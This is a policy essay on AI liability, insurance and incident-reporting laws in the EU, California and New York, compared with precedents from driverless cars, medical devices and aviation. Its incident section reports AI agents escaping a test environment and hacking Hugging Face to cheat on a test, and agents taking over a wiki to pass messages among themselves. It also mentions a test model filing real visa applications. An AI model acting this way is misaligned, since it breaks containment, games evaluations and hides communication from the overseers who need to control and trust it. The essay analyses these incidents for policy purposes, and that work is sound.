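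Evidence from workplace and road accidents is mixed on whether liability improves safety. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that US job deaths would have been more than a fifth higher without workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries regardless of fault. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2003) estimated that laws limiting drivers' liability to one another raised road deaths by about 6%, though an earlier RAND Corporation study found no clear effect.

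Limiting manufacturers' liability can reduce accidents by making users more careful. A 1994 law ended most claims against manufacturers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6% when planes passed that age. Owners, who could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer, flew less at night and took more precautions. Manufacturers could do little about planes they had sold 18 years earlier, but an AI company can update its model every week, so removing its liability would do more to weaken its incentive to improve safety.

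Together, these studies suggest that liability usually changes accident rates by roughly 5% to 20%, and that it improves safety most when the party who pays can prevent the harm. None of them measured AI, and new laws often take effect alongside other changes, so the range is only a rough guide.

### How insurers price the risk

An insurer bases its premium on expected claims. If a company's AI system has a 1% chance of causing a $5 million claim this year, the expected cost is $50,000. The insurer might add 50% for expenses, profit and the capital it must hold, making the premium $75,000. If a human check halves the chance of a claim and the insurer can confirm that the check happens, the premium falls to $37,500. The company then has a reason to pay up to $37,500 a year for the check. If the insurer can't tell careful clients from careless ones, it charges both the same, and the check doesn't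 lower the premium.

Insurers therefore attach conditions, such as an audit before the policy starts. They also make the client bear part of each loss and limit the total they will pay. Limits matter especially for AI because many clients may depend on one model. Among 1,000 independent clients with the risk just described, an insurer would expect about ten claims a year, or $50 million. If a faulty update caused all 1,000 claims at once, the insurer would owe $5 billion.

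An insurer that cannot estimate such a loss may exclude it. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while a narrower one leaves injury and property damage insured. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion that removes cover for almost any use of AI from policies that protect directors and professional firms. Insurers can choose whether to use these exclusions, so their existence does not show how many businesses have lost cover.

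Excluding AI from an insurance policy can improve a firm's incentives, because the firm must then pay for AI losses that its old policy might have covered even though nobody had considered AI. But if the firm cannot pay, its victims get nothing. The largest developers have little cover compared with the harm they could cause. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, less than a third of the damage that California's law treats as catastrophic.

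Dedicated AI policies mostly cover the errors that deployers already rank first. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when a system performs worse than the insurer expected, for example if its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. A single wrong answer like the one Moffatt received would not be enough to trigger a payment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own safety standard.

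Required insurance has made some industries safer. Michigan once had a public fund that paid for leaks from petrol stations' underground tanks and charged owners a price that did not depend on the tanks' condition. Haitao Yin and colleagues found that after the state moved owners to private insurance, which charged more for risky tanks, leaks fell by more than 20% relative to a neighbouring state that kept its fund. When Texas began enforcing a requirement that oil and gas producers post financial guarantees, about 6% of them left the market, and those with poor environmental records were more likely to leave. Judson Boomhower found that pollution fell sharply.

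AI insurers have a harder job than tank insurers. Inspectors can measure a tank's age and material, which predict leaks, but a model's behaviour can change with an update or a new use. Cyber insurance is a closer parallel. RUSI, a British security think tank, concluded in 2021 that such insurance had so far done little to improve companies' defences.

### When liability misdirects effort

Liability may lead firms to spend on measures that protect them in court but make nobody safer. In health care, this is called defensive medicine. Active-duty US service members could not sue over treatment at military hospitals, so Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared their care with that of patients who could sue. Immunity from lawsuits lowered spending on hospital care by about 5% with no measurable harm to patients, so some of the extra care that liability encouraged was probably wasted. In civilian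 hospitals, however, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that patient safety gradually declined after five states capped malpractice damages.

A deployer could respond to liability by writing longer disclaimers and adding legal review, or by concentrating on copyright, because copyright owners have lawyers and can identify their own work. A biased hiring program might then get less attention than before. Shifting more of the safety budget to the harms most likely to lead to lawsuits is an improvement only if those harms also matter most.

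Liability can also encourage secrecy. A company that tests its product thoroughly creates documents that a plaintiff may use to show the company knew of a danger. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states suing OpenAI cite the company's own admissions about agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Other developers may decide it is safer to admit less. Mandatory incident reports raise the same worry because they can supply evidence to courts. A court that treated a failure to test as negligence would weaken this incentive, because ignorance would no longer be a defence.

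Fear of lawsuits can stop useful products as well as dangerous ones. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, US lawsuits over jaw and breast implants also reached companies that had supplied the raw materials. Some large suppliers withdrew from the implant market because their sales there were tiny compared with the possible damages. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that implant patenting fell by about 36% relative to other medical devices. A developer of general-purpose models might similarly refuse to serve hospitals if damages from one hospital's mistake could exceed the developer's revenue from all its medical customers.

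Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *Litigation and Regulation* that unpredictable courts can discourage valuable activity, and that a safety standard set in advance can reduce this problem. A firm that met the standard would face lower damages or none. Such a standard would help a careful hospital decide whether to use a diagnostic system, but a weak one would protect hospitals from claims they ought to face.

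Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, question whether product liability is worth its cost for widely sold goods. They argue that customers already avoid products they know to be dangerous and that regulators already set standards, and they estimate that each dollar of compensation costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. Their argument is fairly strong for a chatbot that gives its paying customers wrong answers, since inaccuracy is the risk deployers already work on most. It is much weaker for people who never chose the product, such as a job applicant or a patient's relative.

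## Mandatory incident reporting

A mandatory reporting law requires a company to tell an authority when its AI system has caused or nearly caused a certain kind of harm. While a lawsuit requires a victim who can trace her loss to software, a report requires only that the company notice the event and recognise that the law covers it. Which harms come to light therefore depends heavily on how the law defines an incident and who has to report one.

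### What a reporting law has to settle

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine US industries where failures can be deadly, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They separate events that caused harm from **near misses**, which could have caused harm but did not. If one in 100 escapes from a test environment did serious damage, a law that covered only damaging events would miss the other 99. Requiring reports of all 100 would give regulators an earlier warning but far more to read.

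Who must report also matters, because knowledge of a harm is often spread across several organisations. US authorities learn about pesticide poisonings from many sources, including farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which draws on at least 11 sources of reports. When AI is used in medicine, knowledge of a harm may be split between the developer, which knows how its model behaves, and the hospital, which knows what happened to the patient.

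A short deadline lets an authority warn others while the danger lasts, but early reports contain more mistakes. Some laws therefore require a brief notice first and a fuller account later. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, a developer sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

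Authorities can use incident reports to learn from mistakes or to punish them. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems do both, because people are less willing to admit mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Publishing the reports adds pressure from customers, investors and courts, which can make a firm bear a larger share of an incident's costs. Confidential reports have this effect only if the regulator acts on them.

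### Duties in the EU, California and New York

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What they must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches | December 2027 for uses such as hiring; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
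| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers, to the EU's AI Office | The same harms; a code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model, that injures or kills someone; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
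| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to the Department of Financial Services | The same as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2027 |

Providers will probably have little to report under Article 73 before December 2027. Its reporting duty still has a start date of 2 August 2026, and the European Commission also gave that date when it announced its draft guidance in 2025. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for those.

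California's and New York's laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. The Californian law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows fines only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

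New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this rule and a new developer-funded office as improvements on California's law. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both state laws could face a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI rules that he considers burdensome.

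Neither state requires anything of a company that only uses somebody else's model. In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system to immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

Mandatory reporting is harder to apply to models that people download and run themselves, because the developer usually cannot see how they are used. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) uses this example to argue for independent reporting on open models and AI agents.

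### A cyberattack and a wave of refusals

Suppose a criminal directs a frontier model to break into a payroll company and wipe its systems, causing $200 million in damage but injuring nobody. Suppose also that a benefits agency's software wrongly denies 20,000 people an average of $5,000 each, or $100 million in total.

| Law | Cyberattack | Benefit refusals |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | No, because the model is not a high-risk system | Yes, if the refusals breach fundamental-rights law or seriously harm people's health |
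| EU, general-purpose models | Probably | Only if such a model led to the refusals and its developer learned of them |
| California | No | No |
| New York | No | No |

The cyberattack does less damage than the two states' $1 billion threshold, but it might not be reportable even if it did $2 billion in damage. Both states count a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades control, and here a criminal is directing the model. If an agent carried out the $2 billion attack by itself, both states would require a report.

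Wrongful refusals of benefits, however many, would not meet the states' definition unless the model had also done one of the dangerous things the definition lists. The EU treats benefit decisions as a high-risk use, but whether an error must be reported depends on its cause. Software that refuses one ethnic group more often would probably breach fundamental-rights law, while a faulty formula that affects everyone alike might not. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of the terms in its definition vague or undefined.

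The agency would also have to recognise the pattern. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud in the 2010s, partly with software that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal over several years. A reporting duty would have helped only if officials had accepted that the accusations were wrong.

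The laws already in force are therefore much closer to the specialists' ranking of risks than to the ranking of someone who needs benefits or medical care. Of the four duties, only the EU's duty for high-risk systems was clearly written with such people in mind, and EU lawmakers have postponed it.

### What companies have reported so far

General-purpose AI developers have reported at least two incidents to EU authorities, and OpenAI reported both. In July 2026, its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test, but stole no customer data (OECD, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI told the EU, but California said the event did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

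California's governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted on its own. The Hugging Face breach would have been more likely to qualify under that wording.

In the other incident, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts on it, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report but would not say when, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the code of practice sets no clear deadline for reporting misbehaviour that does no measurable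 harm.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company. The law doesn't define exactly how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

It is also unclear whether the EU duty covers unreleased models, because it applies once a model is on the market. OpenAI said an internal research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report that breach, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the rules.

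Nobody outside the government can yet count California's incident reports, because developers and members of the public file them through a confidential portal and the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. The first yearly summary, which will be anonymized, is due on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first is due a year later.

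Some companies report incidents without a clear duty to do so. Anthropic told the US government that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Afterwards, in October, the White House said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling them (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

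Authorities can also ask for information, but they have to suspect a problem before they can ask about it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce these rules (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that in October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had gone out of control.

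GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief, recommends requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Developers could object that harmless failures are too common to report one by one. A law could address much of this objection by requiring prompt reports only for serious near misses, such as an agent entering another company's systems, and periodic totals for the rest.

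Fear of lawsuits is a more serious obstacle. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $5 million in damages and lost sales. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance that outsiders find out, and it then loses the same $5 million and pays a fine. Reporting is cheaper only if the fine is more than about $11.7 million. The maximum fines in California and New York are below that. The EU's maximum for developers of general-purpose AI, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, would be enough if the company expected the Commission to impose it. GovAI also suggests trying out safe harbours for developers that report early and candidly. These would lower the cost of reporting, but victims could lose compensation if the protection extended to their claims for damages.

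### Driverless cars

Since June 2021, a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety agency, has required carmakers to report crashes of driverless cars and of cars with driver assistance, meaning software that steers and brakes while a person stays in charge. A crash can qualify if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Companies at first had one day to report the worst crashes, but a 2025 amendment gave them five. The amendment also dropped the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes in which the most serious outcome was a towed car. Minor driverless crashes go into monthly reports.

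NHTSA publishes the reports, although companies can withhold details they consider confidential. The first release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them reported by Tesla. NHTSA warned readers not to compare companies by these counts. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some rivals may learn of a crash only when a customer complains, so better monitoring can make a company's product look more dangerous.

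Crash counts also need to be compared with miles driven. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had found in its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Outsiders can at least check Waymo's crashes against the federal reports, which they could not do for an insurer's software.

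A mandatory report can also mislead. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. Because Cruise was required to report the crash, prosecutors had a false statement to act on.

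The table shows how this and four other problems became known. The details of Waymo's freeway ban come from Fortune, and those of its two November recalls from the motoring site Carscoops.

| Problem | How it came to light | Did the crash order require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian, 2023 | Video of the crash, after incomplete reports | Yes |
| Tesla cars crash in poor visibility, 2024 | Four mandatory reports led NHTSA to investigate | Yes |
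| Waymo cars pass stopped school buses, 2025 | A video in the news and a Texas school district's records | No, because there was no crash |
| Waymo cars enter a closed stretch of freeway, 2026 | Events on the road, where one car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles | No, because Waymo says there was no collision |
| Two Waymo recalls, November 2026 | Recall notices, which a separate law requires | Not as such |

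The school bus cases led Waymo to recall about 3,000 cars in December 2025. The freeway cases led California to bar the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. In both cases a regulator or the company acted before anyone was hurt, without relying on the crash order. The notices for the November recalls were mandatory, because a manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that its vehicles have a safety defect. But this duty begins only once the company has recognised the defect.

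Police, passengers and school bus drivers can see a robotaxi break a traffic rule, but there are no such witnesses when an AI system wrongly refuses someone a benefit. A reporting law that covered only the equivalent of crashes would therefore leave more of the harm unrecorded for benefit decisions than for robotaxis.

### Medical devices and aviation

A reporting system can miss most problems. In 1986, auditors for the US Congress found that hospitals had reported fewer than 1% of their medical device problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The more serious the problem, the less likely they were to report it. Manufacturers already had to report problems, and in 1990 Congress required hospitals to do so too.

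A legal duty to report does not guarantee that reports arrive on time. In a 2025 study, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million reports that manufacturers submitted from 2019 to 2022. About 71% arrived within the required 30 days, around 14% were late, and the rest lacked a valid date. These figures exclude events that manufacturers never reported.

The FDA now receives more than two million device reports a year, which gives some support to the objection that reporting laws overwhelm regulators. To reduce the load, the FDA for years let some manufacturers summarise familiar malfunctions in a database that the public could not see. Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that manufacturers had publicly reported 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while the hidden database held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Surgeons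 who checked the public data would have badly underestimated the risk. The FDA ended the programme and released the old reports.

Medical device reports are so far a poor source of information about AI. Boris Babic and colleagues found roughly 950 reports for about 820 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, and fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Doctors may not report a program that misses a tumour because they may never learn of the mistake, and the FDA's form was designed for hardware that breaks.

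Aviation also has a way to learn about mistakes from the people who made them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines. The FAA began a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports the following year.

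NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty, unless the case involves an accident or a crime. The scheme has collected more than two million reports, and the FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, technicians and other staff, according to Wei and Heim. The reports can show how a mistake happened, but not how often it happens, because they are voluntary.

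A scheme of this kind for AI could collect reports from the nurses and case workers who see software fail. But regulators would still need mandatory reporting or inspections to learn about harms that a company knows about and has a financial reason to tolerate.

### Staff who report against their employer

Employees can expose an incident that their company has decided not to report, but only if they can bear the consequences. California's law forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a serious danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it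 monthly updates on what the company has done in response.

These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger they report must come from a catastrophic risk. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not reports of every danger. Neither provision protects someone who goes to a newspaper first.

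New York dropped whistleblower protection from its final AI safety law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU's general whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, including those who work for deployers. They could protect a case worker who reports a benefits agency's software, provided the software breaks a rule already in force.

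### Whether compulsory disclosure changes conduct

Two older disclosure laws, one on greenhouse gases and one on mines, provide good evidence. Saeri and colleagues cite an 8% cut in British companies' emissions as a precedent for AI. That figure comes from Downar and colleagues (2021), who compared emissions from British listed companies' industrial sites with those of similar companies elsewhere in Europe, before and after the British companies had to start publishing their total emissions in annual reports in 2013. The British companies showed no clear loss of gross margin.

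Each site's emissions were already public under the EU's carbon market. The new law mainly put a company's total where its investors would see it, which suggests that a figure in an annual report can matter even if specialists could already have calculated it. The study covers only companies with sites large enough to take part in that market. Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, which could account for some of the difference.

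In the United States, a 2010 law required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports, although these records, too, were already online. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) found that after the law, safety citations at these owners' mines fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% relative to other mines, while productivity fell by about 0.9%. The lower productivity suggests that some of the improvement cost the owners money, as real safety work often would. Congress passed the law after an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia, and listed companies may have had other reasons to become more careful after that.

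Publishing figures can also lead to worse decisions. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgeons' patients, surgeons and hospitals chose healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse. An insurer that had to publish its AI-related denials might similarly move difficult cases to human reviewers and deny just as many claims.

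The 8% and 13% are probably higher than what AI reporting could achieve. Companies can measure emissions from the fuel they burn, and inspectors visit mines even if the owner hasn't invited them. But an AI company can reduce its incident count by monitoring its systems less. California's deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, and New York's only when the developer has reason to believe one has occurred, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents may have none to report.
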